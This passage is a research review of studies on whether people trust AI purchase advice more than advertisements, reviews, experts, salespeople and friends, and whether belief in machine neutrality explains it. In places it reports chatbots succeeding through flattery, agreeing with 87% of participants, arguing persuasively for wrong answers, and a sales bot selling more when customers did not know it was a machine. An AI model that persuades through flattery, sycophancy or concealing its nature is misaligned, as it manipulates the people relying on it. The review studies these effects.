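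In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared chatbots with human advisers and gave participants feedback on both. People followed the chatbots 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A good record also helped the chatbots more than the humans. However, the chatbots and the humans wrote their own arguments, so the advice differed as well as its source. Conversations with a chatbot were substantially more persuasive than a bare hint stating its answer, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The chatbots' advantage may therefore come mainly from what they wrote rather than from what people believe about machines.

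Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) studied a decision with no correct answer in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The researchers truthfully told everyone what kind of adviser they would have and promised to carry out the winner's decision.

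People rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy, rational and convincing than the human ones, by 0.9 to 1 standard deviation, which is a large gap for a psychology experiment. But the average donation was £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The data weakly to moderately support the conclusion that there was no difference.

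Trust in AI may still affect behaviour. When the AI and human advisers suggested a sum, the averages were almost the same, £36.70 and £35.90, so a person who trusted the AI more had no reason to donate a different amount. Without a conversation partner, the same model gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 trials. It seems to have adapted to the people it was advising, and 87% of the AI advisers endorsed what the participant wanted to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The AI also wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers. Maier and colleagues have shown that stated trust can rise a lot without any change in an incentivised decision, but a better test of reliance would need advisers who recommend different things.

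### Competence or neutrality

In the weight-guessing experiment, people relied more on advice when it was described as coming from an algorithm. A belief that machines are neutral cannot easily explain this, because both descriptions of the advice referred to guesses by earlier participants, who had nothing to gain by misleading anyone about a stranger's weight. People can evidently prefer a machine's advice even when no adviser has a hidden motive. The "algorithm" label might still have suggested freedom from human prejudice, which is one form of neutrality, but it would have suggested skill at calculation just as readily.

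When Logg and colleagues asked 226 people to define an algorithm, 42% described mathematics, equations or calculation, 26% a step-by-step procedure, 14% logic or a formula, and 18% something else. Impartiality was not among the main categories, though participants were defining the word, not explaining why they would trust an algorithm.

Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to compare the model with a human forecaster on eight qualities, all of them forecasting skills. People thought that humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and that the model was better at avoiding obvious errors and weighing information consistently. Consistency comes closest to impartiality, because a forecaster who weighs the same facts the same way for every applicant does not favour any of them, but a consistent system can still favour whoever pays for it.

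*Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) presents a theoretical model that also has no separate term for an adviser's motives. In the model, a person approves an answer from a human or an algorithm if its expected quality is at least as great as her distaste for that kind of source. Aversion to algorithms can therefore come from a belief that they are less able or from a dislike of using them. A person who suspects a human adviser of pushing a product would expect worse advice from him, and the model would treat her suspicion as a low opinion of his ability. In Antoniou's experiment, people judging answers to economic questions did not systematically favour those from human economists over those from AI chatbots.

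Maier and colleagues also asked how manipulative the adviser seemed, which is closer to a question about motives. People found advisers less manipulative the more the advisers agreed with and reassured them, and the correlation was almost the same for AI (−0.41) and human advisers (−0.40). People may take agreement as a sign of good faith, much as Cheng and colleagues' participants called an AI objective while it took their side. Neither kind of adviser had a share in the £97, so these ratings cannot show how people would judge one that did. To separate the belief that an adviser is accurate from the belief that it is disinterested, researchers would have to give some advisers a stake in the decision while keeping the quality of their advice the same.

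## Do shoppers trust AI recommendations more than ads, reviews and salespeople?

Shoppers say they trust the best-known AI assistants more than influencers and social media, but less than friends and family. AI's advantage is smaller in experiments. When researchers attribute the same recommendation to a machine or to a person, the machine usually does about as well for practical purchases, and sometimes better, but it often does worse for purchases made for pleasure. Most people who shop with AI check its suggestions elsewhere before they buy.

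### Advertisements, influencers and social media

The RTB House survey in which 42% of Americans called AI unbiased also measured how much people trust different sources when they shop. PPC Land reports that 43% of the Americans trusted ChatGPT "mostly" or "very much", and the same share trusted Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search results. In Britain, France and Japan combined, the figures were 41% for ChatGPT and 35% for AI Overviews. The table shows the top AI tools' lead over other sources in percentage points.

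| Source | AI's lead in the US | AI's lead in Britain, France and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Influencers | 20 | 25 |
| Newspapers | 16 | 12 |
| Major media | 15 | 16 |
| Instagram | 11 | 17 |
| Facebook | 11 | 22 |
| TikTok | 8 | 18 |

Only some of the AI tools have these leads. Just 23% of the Americans trusted Claude and 21% trusted Grok, about the same as for influencers. A belief that machines have nothing to gain would raise trust in all four tools equally, so familiarity probably explains much of the difference.

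The ranking as PPC Land reports it has no entry for advertisements. Trust in Instagram is a poor substitute for trust in ads, because someone who distrusts Instagram may be thinking of its ads, its influencers or the strangers who post there. Wien and Peluso's *Influence of human versus AI recommenders* cites research suggesting that consumers don't usually see AI recommenders as commercial actors trying to persuade them, which is a reason to expect shoppers to trust AI more than ads.

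That perception may be out of date, or people may hold it only until someone mentions advertisers. When PartnerCentric mentioned them to survey respondents, most said advertisers already influenced chatbots' shopping advice.

Most research on AI recommendations compares them with human ones, according to *The Impact of Humans vs. AI Recommendation on Consumer Reactions to Products* (Mazzù, Andria and colleagues, 2025). The evidence on how they compare with advertisements and influencers is therefore mainly what people say in surveys. A direct test would show two groups the same text about the same headphones, labelled as an advertisement for one group and as a chatbot's answer for the other, and compare how many people in each group bought them.

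### Practical products and products for pleasure

Whether people prefer a machine's recommendation or a person's depends heavily on what they want from the product. People lean towards AI when they care about a product's practical ("utilitarian") qualities, and towards humans when they care about its sensory ("hedonic") qualities. Longoni and Cian call this the word-of-machine effect in *When Consumers Trust AI Recommendations—or Resist Them*. According to Boston University's *When Do We Trust AI's Recommendations More Than People's?*, the evidence comes from ten experiments with over 3,000 people.

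In one of these experiments, participants chose between a property picked by a realtor's "proprietary algorithm" and one suggested by a human realtor, according to Darden, the University of Virginia business school where Cian works. They chose the algorithm's property 60% of the time when prompted to think in practical terms, and the human's 76% of the time when prompted to think about how much fun it might be to live there.

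In another experiment, participants ate one of two identical chocolate cakes. The researchers said that an AI chocolatier had selected the ingredients of one and a human chocolatier those of the other. People rated the AI's cake as healthier but less tasty. A third experiment asked participants to imagine buying a winter coat. The more weight they gave to practical features such as breathability, the more they preferred an AI's help to a human's. The reverse was true for sensory features such as the type of fabric.

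Longoni and Cian attribute the effect to people's belief that AI is better at judging practical qualities and humans are better at judging sensory ones, even though AI already chooses flower arrangements and invents flavours for food companies. Beliefs about the adviser's motives would not produce this pattern, because an adviser that earns no commission has as little reason to mislead people about a scarf as about a snow shovel. In the property experiment, the algorithm belonged to a realtor, and realtors normally profit from a sale whether a person or an algorithm suggests the house.

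Customers who wanted advice matched to their own unusual preferences resisted AI recommendations for both kinds of product. This fits the Capability–Personalization Framework, under which people prefer a human when they want a decision tailored to them. Resistance disappeared when a human made the final recommendation. In a study of chocolate bars, participants accepted a human chocolatier's recommendation as readily when an AI had first narrowed down the options as when the human worked alone.

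The belief about competence seems to have survived so far, although Wien and Peluso suspected it would fade as people got used to AI that recommends restaurants and films. In two studies in *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), participants consistently judged that AI decides by reason and humans by emotion.

### Customer reviews

Wien and Peluso ran three experiments with paid online participants to compare recommendations from AI with those from other customers. In the first, 177 people imagined shopping for a laptop and saw a recommendation for a model from a fictional brand. Some saw an ordinary name and a generic icon of a person beside it, while others saw a robot's head and read that it came from a virtual agent based on AI. The recommendation described the laptop as either exciting for games or useful for work.

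Participants then rated the laptop from 1 to 7. When it was for entertainment, they gave it 5.80 on average if a person had recommended it and 5.10 if an AI had. When it was for work, the averages were 5.50 and 5.46, too close to count as a difference. The evidence that the laptop's purpose mattered was borderline (p = 0.05).

The second experiment, on headphones, examined why people respond better to a human recommender. After reading a recommendation, 195 participants rated how likely they were to buy the headphones, then how well they understood what the recommender thought and felt (which psychologists call mentalizing) and how much the message related to them personally. Participants felt they understood the human better than the AI, by nearly one point out of seven, when the headphones were for music and games, but there was no significant difference when they were for concentrating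 at work.

A mediation analysis suggested that people who understood the recommender better found the advice more relevant to themselves and were therefore more inclined to buy. But participants had stated their intention to buy first, so someone who already liked the headphones could easily have decided afterwards that she understood the person who recommended them.

The third experiment compared two AI recommenders for a smartphone, one with a human-like face and name and one that looked like a robot. When the phone was for entertainment, 245 participants understood the human-like AI better, and the analysis linked this better understanding to a stronger intention to buy. If a human-like face and name can reduce the advantage that human recommenders have over AI, part of that advantage comes from how easily a reader can imagine someone enjoying the product.

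Wien and Peluso present this as an alternative to explanations based on trust. They chose ordinary consumers as the human source because such people have no stake in promoting a brand. Both sources therefore seemed disinterested, so the AI had no advantage from seeming neutral. The results might have differed if participants had suspected that the manufacturer wrote the review.

Mazzù and colleagues cite a study in which spoken AI recommendations persuaded people more than written online reviews, particularly for products that buyers can judge before purchase. Because the study compared speech with text, the result may reflect the medium rather than the source. In PartnerCentric's survey, however, more people named Reddit or review sites than AI as the least biased source on the internet.

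### Experts

Mazzù and colleagues set their three experiments in an imaginary online electronics shop. They used a notebook computer as a search product, which buyers can assess from a list of specifications, and a virtual reality headset as an experience product, which buyers have to try. In the first experiment, 485 Americans and Britons each saw one of these products, recommended either by the shop's "cutting-edge" AI or by industry experts.

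People were slightly more inclined to follow the AI than the experts (4.44 against 4.19 on a seven-point scale), but they rated the experts as more credible (4.91 against 4.72). The AI scored higher on transparency, meaning how open, clear and complete the source seemed, but only for the notebook (4.83 against 4.30). The researchers conclude that AI seems more transparent for products that people can judge from specifications, and that this makes them more willing to follow it.

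The differences in that experiment are small, and the evidence for them is weaker than reported. The paper gives p-values of 0.008 and 0.009 for the three overall comparisons, but the test statistics beside them correspond to p-values between about 0.03 and 0.05.

The second experiment, with 247 people, replaced the ordinary experts with a "super expert" who had over 30 years of experience, official certificates and numerous awards. People were now more inclined to follow the human than the AI, by 5.04 to 4.39, and rated him more than a point higher on credibility. However, the description also called him reliable and his recommendations accurate, and did not praise the AI in a comparable way. An AI with a published record of 30 years of good advice might also have scored higher.

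The third experiment, with 293 participants, also tested advice from the super expert and the AI together. The average intention to follow the advice was 5.64 for the AI alone, 5.19 for the super expert alone and 5.24 for the two together. The AI alone scored much higher than the combination for the notebook (5.90 against 4.93), but the difference was not significant for the headset. Adding a human to an AI therefore doesn't always help, though it did with Longoni and Cian's chocolate bars.

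The AI's score also rose from 4.39 in the second experiment to 5.64 in the third, although it recommended the same products in the same way. This difference between two groups of participants is larger than any gap between the AI and the experts, so the super expert's lead in the second experiment may not be reliable. In the third, he trailed the AI by 0.45 points, more than the ordinary experts did in the first. It is therefore unclear from these experiments whether an impressive human competes better with AI than an ordinary one. Mazzù and colleagues cite a meta-analysis suggesting that he does, because aversion to algorithms was more likely when researchers described the human adviser as highly competent.

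### Salespeople

The experts in Mazzù and colleagues' shop were similar to sales staff, because the shop employed them, but participants only imagined buying something. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) measured real purchases. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive a sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times*, the customers came from a financial services company, and the researchers varied whether people learned that the caller was a bot at the start of the call, after the conversation, after buying something or not at all.

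When customers did not know they were talking to a machine, a phone sales bot sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they knew from the start, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers who knew were curt, ended calls sooner, and thought the bot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

The calls were highly structured, so the bot offered much the same things whether or not customers knew it was a bot, but knowing changed their opinion of it. Customers also knew that a company was trying to sell them something, so they had little reason to think the bot was neutral. The experiment therefore can't show how people react to a general chat assistant that they choose to consult, but it does show that being a machine is no advantage in itself. Customers with more experience of AI reacted less strongly to learning that it was a bot, and many more people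 have such experience now than in 2019.

Mazzù and colleagues cite a study of second-hand goods in which buyers saw more objectivity, and were willing to pay more, when an AI was involved than when they dealt with the seller alone. This fits the popular explanation, that shoppers trust AI because they think it is neutral, better than most of the other evidence, because a private seller plainly gains from a high price. But "objectivity" could also mean that the AI knows what a used phone is worth, rather than that it has no stake in the sale. Mazzù and colleagues also mention findings that people feel less judged by machines when a purchase is embarrassing, which is a reason to avoid shop assistants that is unrelated to sales commissions.

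Shoppers do seem to care who runs the AI. L.E.K. Consulting's *Thanks to AI, Consumers Are Arriving at Brand and Retailer Sites* reports an April 2026 survey of 2,650 Americans who had used AI to decide on a purchase. They saw stand-alone assistants such as ChatGPT as more objective than the AI in retailers' sites or search results, and tended to trust them more. L.E.K., which advises consumer brands, gives no figures for this comparison. RTB House's figures show a similar gap outside the United States, where trust in ChatGPT was six points higher than trust in Google's AI Overviews, but Americans trusted the two equally.

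### Friends and family

Friends and family are the only source in the RTB House ranking that people trust more than AI. Among Americans, 59% trust them, as do 56% of people in the other three countries, compared with 44% for the leading AI tool.

The experiments in this field are a poor guide to whether shoppers trust AI more than their friends, since Wien and Peluso compared it with strangers, Longoni and Cian with chocolatiers and realtors, and Mazzù and colleagues with experts. Like a disinterested machine, a friend usually has nothing to gain from the sale, but she also knows the shopper's taste and wishes her well. Mayer and colleagues call this goodwill benevolence, which such a machine lacks.

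In a study cited by Mazzù and colleagues, people were less willing to use AI to choose presents for close friends than for casual acquaintances, because they doubted that it could match a close friend's preferences or express what the relationship meant.

### Why people check advice that they rank highly

A source can rank near the top even if most people distrust it, as long as they distrust the others more. PPC Land uses this difference between relative and absolute trust to explain the contrast between RTB House's ranking and a Yelp study from April 2026, in which only 15% of users trusted AI search results. But that explains only part of the contrast, because RTB House also found that 43% of Americans trusted ChatGPT at least "mostly", which is an absolute share. It is less than half, but still well above 15%. The rest of the gap probably comes from the questions, since people may judge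 an assistant they have chosen more kindly than "AI search results" in general.

The review site Yelp found that 63% of users double-check AI results against news sites and review platforms. The discussion forum Reddit found in a survey of 20,441 people that half of American shoppers check AI recommendations on Reddit before buying. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI needs a human second opinion. L.E.K., which has no such site to promote, found that 94% of the AI users it surveyed confirmed what the AI told them before completing a purchase. They searched the web (48%), read reviews or other sources (47%), went to a retailer's website (41%) or asked someone who worked in a shop (28%).

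These figures are weaker evidence of distrust than they appear. In the same survey, 66% of AI users thought that the tools gave accurate results, so at least 60% thought them accurate and still checked. A visit to a retailer's website counts as checking, although many people go there to see the price and place the order. People also check more when a mistake would be more serious. *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* (Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen, 2026) reports that most shoppers verify AI recommendations, especially for expensive or health-related purchases.

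Broderick (2026), in *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands*, reports that consumers reject about six in ten products that AI shopping assistants suggest. This does not by itself show that shoppers distrust the assistants, which usually suggest several products to a person who wants one. A shopper who buys one of five suggested pairs of headphones has followed the assistant's advice but rejected 80% of its suggestions. To tell whether people distrust AI more than other sources, researchers would need a comparable rejection rate, such as the rate for salespeople who suggest the same number of products.

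In *Shoppers burned by bad AI recommendations*, Walk-Morris (2026) reports a survey in which some consumers regretted purchases that AI had suggested. But bad experiences seem to keep few people from using AI for shopping. Among Americans who had not used it for shopping, L.E.K. found that 24% preferred other sources and 17% didn't trust the information, while only 4% gave a poor earlier experience as their main reason.

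People are less willing to let AI buy for them than to trust its advice, and their willingness depends on what they could lose. RTB House asked whether respondents would let an AI tool spend up to $250 of their money on an item that met their requirements. With a seven-day right of return, 42% of American Millennials and 22% of baby boomers said yes. Without it, the shares fell to 34% and 11%. The purchase was hypothetical, but the answers fit Mayer and colleagues' observation that people will follow a source they only partly trust when the risk is small.

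Checking also protects shoppers against some failings better than others. A shopper who looks up the headphones a chatbot recommended can find out whether the battery lasts as long as claimed, but probably not whether a payment led the chatbot to recommend that pair over an equally good one. If she reads the same reviews the chatbot drew on, her check is not independent of the chatbot's advice.

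## Does the belief that machines have no motives produce the trust?

The belief that a machine has nothing to gain seems to raise people's trust in it when they are already worried about someone's self-interest. It is still unknown whether this belief explains why shoppers trust AI purchase advice. The experiments that come closest to testing it concern company ethics, unwelcome prices, credit card details and the division of money, and none had a chatbot recommend a product. Most of their results could also have other explanations, especially the belief that machines are more competent than people.

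### An AI that polices a company's ethics

In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) ran five studies on moral compliance (upholding ethical rules that someone else has already set, such as a ban on forced labour). They expected people to prefer an AI to do this, because a human might bend the rules for money, which an AI has no use for.

In the first study, 259 people read about an athletic shoe company that had put either an AI system called Evalu8 or one of its executives in charge of checking that it made its shoes ethically. The researchers described both agents' training and tasks in the same words and told everyone that the company had financial reasons to cut corners. On a seven-point scale, people's intention to buy the shoes averaged 4.88 when the AI was in charge and 4.53 when the executive was. A second study, with 396 students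 at an Australian university, found slightly larger differences for milk (5.14 against 4.64) and T-shirts (4.86 against 4.48).

The third study added a measure of motives. In it, 299 people read about a bank. They rated how appropriately the agent had acted and how willing they would be to bank there before rating the agent's ulterior motives. They rated the AI's ulterior motives at 3.02 out of seven and the human's at 4.36. The combined rating of the agent's conduct and willingness to use the bank was 5.24 for the AI and 4.21 for the human.

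Nyilasy and colleagues used mediation analysis to estimate how much of that gap was due to suspicion about the agents' motives. They multiplied the difference in suspected motives between the two agents by the increase in ratings for each one-point drop in suspicion. This gave an indirect effect of 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.38.

The share of the gap this represents depends on how the researchers coded the two agents. If the human was 0 and the AI was 1, the effect is 0.28, or 27% of the gap. If the codes were −1 and +1, the agents are two units apart, so the effect is 0.56, or 54%. The article does not give the coding, but its standard error of 0.05 fits −1 and +1, since the other coding would produce about 0.08 with these data. Motives therefore probably account for about half of the gap in the statistical sense.

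Even that half may not be an effect of perceived motives. The researchers randomly assigned people to read about the AI or the human, so the label must have caused the differences in both suspicion and ratings. But they did not randomly assign levels of suspicion. Someone who thinks an AI is more thorough than a person may both rate the bank higher and judge the AI's motives more kindly, and the analysis would then attribute an effect of perceived competence to perceived motives. Giving both agents the same training does not rule this out, because readers may still assume that an AI can check a thousand suppliers without getting tired. Some people may also have decided first that they liked the bank and then inferred that its agent must be honest.

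The scenarios also supplied part of the human agent's motive. In the shoe study, he was one of the company's executives, and the researchers had just reminded participants that the company could profit from lax standards. Participants could conclude that he had more to gain than Evalu8 without holding any general belief about machines.

In the fifth study, the researchers removed the word "executive" and named the human agent Everett. They asked 302 Americans to place a slider between Everett (0) and the AI, Evalu8 (100), to show which would lead to more ethical outcomes at a clothing company. The average was 46.89 when the job was to apply existing rules and 34.47 when it was to decide what the rules should be. People rated the AI more favorably for applying rules, but even then the average was only near the midpoint.

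When participants in the clothing study explained their answers in their own words, 35% mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives if its job was to apply rules, compared with 18% if its job was to set them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal disputes, only 7% to 8% called the AI objective. The rates were probably higher in the clothing study because its introduction explained how the company could raise its profits by tolerating bad suppliers.

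### Telling people that the agent has put profit first

If people prefer the AI because they think it has no ulterior motives, the preference should disappear once they learn otherwise. Nyilasy and colleagues tested this in their fourth study, with 601 people, using the shoe company. They told half the participants that the agent, whether AI or human, had previously put financial gain ahead of ethical guidelines.

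| | No information about past conduct | Agent had put profit first |
|---|---|---|
| Intention to buy, AI in charge | 4.85 | 3.49 |
| Intention to buy, human in charge | 4.53 | 3.19 |
| Suspected ulterior motives, AI | 2.89 | 4.84 |
| Suspected ulterior motives, human | 3.64 | 5.34 |

The information reduced people's intention to buy by 1.36 points with the AI and 1.34 with the human. The AI's lead was 0.32 without the information and 0.30 with it, although the researchers had predicted it would disappear.

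They argue that the information failed to make the two agents look equally self-interested because people deeply believe that humans are prone to self-interest. The ratings partly support this. People still suspected the human more, and the gap in suspicion shrank by only a third, from 0.75 to 0.50 points. If motives explained all of the AI's lead, the lead should also have shrunk by about a third, to roughly 0.2 points. A study of this size cannot reliably distinguish 0.2 from 0.3, so the result does not refute the neutrality account.

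The unchanged lead also doesn't support the idea that people trust AI because they believe it has no motives. The lead could come from something the news about profit didn't affect, such as a belief that an AI applies rules more consistently. The researchers repeated the mediation analysis and again found an indirect effect through suspected motives, but that analysis has the same weakness as the one in the bank study.

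For purchase advice, how far trust fell may matter more than the AI's lead. After hearing about the agent's past conduct, people marked the AI down as heavily as the human, so being a machine gave it no protection. However, the news described the agent's actions as well as its motives. An agent that has ignored the rules before is bad at enforcing them, so someone who cared only about competence would also have marked it down.

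### Bad offers and credit card details

If people believe that machines have no motives, they should forgive a machine more easily than a person for treating them badly, and give it less credit for treating them well. Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022) report both reactions in *Bad News?*. When an offer is worse than expected, such as an Uber ride home that costs three times as much as the ride downtown, people are more likely to accept it, and more satisfied, if it comes from an AI than if it comes from a person. When an offer is better than expected, they respond more favourably to a person. The researchers think this is because people see neither selfishness nor kindness behind what an AI does.

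This is hard to explain by competence alone, because people who simply thought an AI was better at setting prices should accept its good offers at least as gladly as a person's. The role of intentions is also easier to see here because when the researchers made the AI look more human, people attributed stronger intentions to it and responded better to its good offers. The American Marketing Association's *Strategies for leveraging AI in the customer experience* warns companies that a humanlike AI can also arouse suspicion when it delivers bad news or asks for sensitive information. A chat assistant converses much as a person does, so people may see motives in it more readily than in a pricing algorithm.

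In the University of Kentucky's *AI bot vs live agent*, Garvey describes the effect as a "blind spot" that leads people to accept an offer from an AI that they would refuse from a human. But an unexpectedly high price is obvious to the buyer. The woman shopping for headphones usually can't tell that a recommendation is poor, so she has no disappointment to forgive. The research on bad offers is therefore evidence of how people react to a disappointment they can see, and much weaker evidence of whether they believe a recommendation.

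Other research on bad news has mixed results. Chao and Choi report in *When AI Is the Bearer of Bad News* that people accept bad news more readily when an AI made the decision. Digital Journal's *How does AI make us feel about ourselves?* describes a study led by Gizem Yalcin Williams at the University of Texas at Austin, in which people were happier to hear good news from a human but felt the same about bad news from either source. The two findings may be compatible, since someone can feel as bad about a rejection by a machine as by a person and still be less inclined to fight the machine's decision.

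A bargaining experiment at University College Dublin suggests another reason people accept bad offers. According to TechRound, participants played a game with real payouts in which they could accept or reject an offer of, for example, ten cents, and they accepted worse deals from a machine than from a person. The researchers link this to the idea that AI acts from reason and humans from emotion. On that account, people see a low offer as the result of a calculation when it comes from a machine and as an insult when it comes from a person. This explanation does not require them to believe that the machine gains nothing.

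In the credit card experiment in Sundar and Kim's *Machine heuristic*, people with a strong prior belief in the heuristic were more willing than others to give their card details to a machine travel agent, but no more willing to give them to a human one. This suggests that they were not just more trusting or careless in general. Penn State suggests that people may have faith in machines because machines do not gossip and have no unlawful designs on anyone's information. Having no unlawful designs is a matter of motive, but a traveller may also prefer the machine because she thinks it stores her card number safely. The researchers measured people's trust in machines with five statements and did not try to change it, so those who scored high may also have differed in other ways, such as their experience with technology.

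### Seeing impartiality without choosing it

Nyilasy and colleagues cite earlier experiments showing that people recognise AI's impartiality, but the same experiments show that people may not act on it. In one, 119 people imagined applying for jobs at two companies, one where a human resources manager would judge their application and one where an AI would. On a scale from −10 (the manager is more impartial) to +10 (the AI is), the average answer was 4.18. Yet 77% preferred the manager, and on average people thought the manager gave them a better chance of getting the job. One participant objected that a machine would not take their charm into account. Of those who chose the AI, 93% gave its lack of bias as the reason.

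In a second experiment, 369 people chose whether a biased human or an AI that ignored characteristics such as race and age should make decisions about hiring, layoffs, loans and university admission. When the human's bias favoured them, 63% chose the human, compared with only 19% when it went against them. When they did not know which way the bias went, 63% chose the AI. In a third experiment, people who imagined that their profession looked down on them were about twice as likely as highly respected people to choose an AI interviewer (41% against 19%).

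A shopper who suspects that a salesperson earns a commission is in much the same position as an applicant who expects the manager to be biased against her. These results therefore support the popular explanation for people who have that suspicion when they choose whom to ask. But in the second experiment, the researchers told participants about the bias and described the AI as free of it. The experiment therefore shows that people value impartiality when they are assured of it, but not how often they assume an AI is impartial without being told.

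Chugunova and Luhan (2024), in *Ruled by robots*, found that the possibility of bias made no difference when real money was at stake. Participants earned tokens through luck, effort and talent, and were then paired up. Each pair chose whether a person or an algorithm would redistribute their earnings fairly. The person received a flat fee, so they had nothing to gain from the decision. The algorithm based its decisions on a survey of 506 people's views of what was fair.

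To create the possibility of bias, the researchers told some participants which of two paintings the person deciding and each member of the pair had preferred. Earlier research had found that a shared preference as trivial as this can lead people to favour their own group. Participants chose the algorithm 63.25% of the time without this information and 63.89% with it. Whether the likely bias would help or hurt them also made no difference.

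Participants who knew about the paintings rated the decisions about a third of a point less fair on a seven-point scale, so they did notice the possibility of favouritism. But it didn't affect their choice between a human and the algorithm. Most chose the algorithm, yet participants later rated human decisions about a quarter of a point fairer than the algorithm's. The researchers considered whether people were avoiding the whims of a single individual, but the choice was unrelated to attitudes to risk. Impartiality does not seem to be what attracted most of them to the algorithm. Still, a shared taste in paintings is a much weaker reason for suspicion than a sales commission, so the experiment shows only that people can prefer an algorithm without worrying about a human's motives.

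Readers in Waddell's experiment on automated news found the supposed AI author less trustworthy than the human one. This is harder to reconcile with the neutrality account, because if people trusted machines for having no agenda, they should have found the AI author more trustworthy.

### Rival explanations

Perceived competence is the strongest rival explanation because it can account for trust even when no adviser has a motive to hide, as in the experiment on guessing a man's weight. It also predicts that trust will depend on the adviser's record and, as in the word-of-machine effect, on the product. The neutrality account predicts neither, but it does predict that people will favor AI over a human adviser more strongly when the human has more to gain. They should favor AI most over a salesperson on commission and not at all over a friend who earns nothing. In surveys, people do trust friends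 more than AI, but friends have other advantages besides having nothing to gain.

Convenience can explain why people use a chatbot even if they don't trust it much. People who use chatbots for convenience should keep using them after they begin to suspect that advertisers influence the advice. If they use chatbots because they believe them to be neutral, that suspicion should drive many of them away. The PartnerCentric respondents who trusted chatbots despite suspecting advertisers' influence fit convenience or competence better than neutrality. Answers to a questionnaire about trust may also reflect satisfaction with a service that saved someone an hour of reading reviews.

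Fluent and confident prose could raise trust whatever readers believe about who wrote it. If so, a chatbot's recommendation should work as well under a person's name, and less well if the chatbot hedges or writes clumsily. If trust came from a belief in neutrality, the label should matter and the style should not. When Wien and Peluso kept the recommendation the same, labeling it as AI gave it no advantage. AI did better in the live conversations that Jones, Maier and their colleagues studied, where it wrote its own text. These studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but together they suggest that the text contributes more to trust than the label does.

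Argument quality is separate from writing quality, because a well-written recommendation can rest on poor reasons. If a chatbot persuades people through good reasons, it should lose its advantage when it names a product without explaining the choice. A shopper who knows a lot about headphones should also be hard to persuade with weak reasons, whoever gives them. Under the neutrality account, people are less wary of a chatbot, so its weak reasons should persuade them nearly as well as its strong ones. Jones and colleagues' chatbots did argue for wrong answers as persuasively as for right ones when participants got no feedback. But the questions were so hard that participants may have examined the arguments closely and still missed the flaw.

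These explanations can all be true of the same shopper, and their strength may vary between purchases. Researchers can still tell them apart by changing one feature of the advice at a time.

| If people follow the chatbot because of | They should follow it less when | It should make little difference when |
|---|---|---|
| its neutrality | they learn of any commission, even a harmless one | the same reasons appear in clumsy prose |
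| its competence | they see its recommendations turn out badly | a commission only decides between equally good products |
| its convenience | a human adviser answers just as quickly | they suspect that advertisers influence it |
| its fluent prose | it expresses the same reasons hesitantly | the same text appears under a person's name |
| its arguments | it names a product without giving reasons | the same reasons appear in clumsy prose |

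Asking shoppers about the chatbot's motives before they choose could make them suspicious, and asking afterwards would repeat the problem in the bank study. A better test would vary what shoppers know about the adviser's interests, let them spend real money and compare what they buy.

Revealing an ordinary commission would not show whether shoppers had trusted the chatbot for its neutrality or its competence. A shopper who learns that a manufacturer pays the chatbot may trust it less because it has an interest in the sale, or because she expects it to recommend worse headphones. Researchers would need a payment that gives the chatbot an interest in the sale without changing the expected quality of its recommendation. For example, they could tell shoppers that independent tests had rated two pairs as equally good and that the commission had only decided which of them the chatbot named. A shopper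 who valued the chatbot for its competence would have no reason to trust it less, while one who valued its neutrality would.

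## Does trust fall when people learn that someone profits from the advice?

Many people say they would trust AI advice less if advertisers influenced it. But when researchers told investors that a bank stood to gain from their choice, the investors followed the bank's chatbot as often as others followed a chatbot with no stated interest.

If shoppers trust a chatbot because they think it has nothing to gain, they should trust it less when they learn that its owner profits from its advice. Trust could also fall because they expect worse products, so a result showing no fall is more informative. It suggests that their belief in the chatbot's neutrality contributed little to their trust, provided they noticed and understood what they were told.

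### What people say about sponsored advice

PSE Consulting surveyed 4,250 adults in Britain, the United States, France and Germany who use AI when they shop online. TechRound reports that 40% of them, and 48% of those in Britain, said advertising would reduce their trust in AI recommendations. Ipsos found a similar share, 46%, across 32 countries.

PSE also asked people to choose between a free shopping assistant influenced by advertising and a paid one that gives fully impartial advice. 43% chose the free assistant and 27% chose the paid one. These percentages aren't enough to support TechRound's conclusion that consumers choose sponsored assistants while admitting that they trust them less. The 43% who chose the free assistant and the 40% who would lose trust add up to only 83% of the sample, so they could be entirely different people. At least 13% would lose trust and still not pay for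 impartial advice, since only 27% would pay for it.

The question also mixes impartiality with price, since someone may value impartial advice and still refuse another subscription. PSE could have measured the effect of impartiality alone by offering two free assistants, one of them sponsored, and counting how many people picked the sponsored one.

In PSE's poll, half of the respondents aged 55 and over said that advertising would reduce their trust, compared with about a third of those under 35. Yet in YouGov's poll, younger Americans were more likely than older ones to trust AI to be unbiased. If young people trusted AI because they believed it was unbiased, advertising should reduce their trust more than it reduces older people's, but PSE found the opposite. The comparison is loose, because the polls covered different countries and PSE's older respondents had all taken up AI shopping.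 Still, it suggests that many young shoppers trust AI for some other reason.

Chris Jones, PSE's managing director, thinks that consumers are carrying over a "long standing digital bargain" from search engines and social media, in which they put up with commercial influence in return for a free service. If he is right, many of them already expect this influence and discount the advice for it, so a disclosure would not lower their trust further. PartnerCentric's finding that 78% of consumers thought advertisers already influenced chatbots' shopping advice fits this account.

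### Experiments with AI sellers

If the popular explanation is right, news of a profit motive should hurt an AI seller more than a human one, because customers already suspect the human. Farmer and Harding's *Artificial Persuasion* (2026), which Tannenbaum cites, reports roughly this pattern. Explicit signs of a profit motive could reduce what people were willing to pay for products an AI recommended, relative to products a human recommended. But in Nyilasy and colleagues' study of a shoe company, news that the agent had put profit first lowered buying intentions by almost the same amount for the AI and the human.

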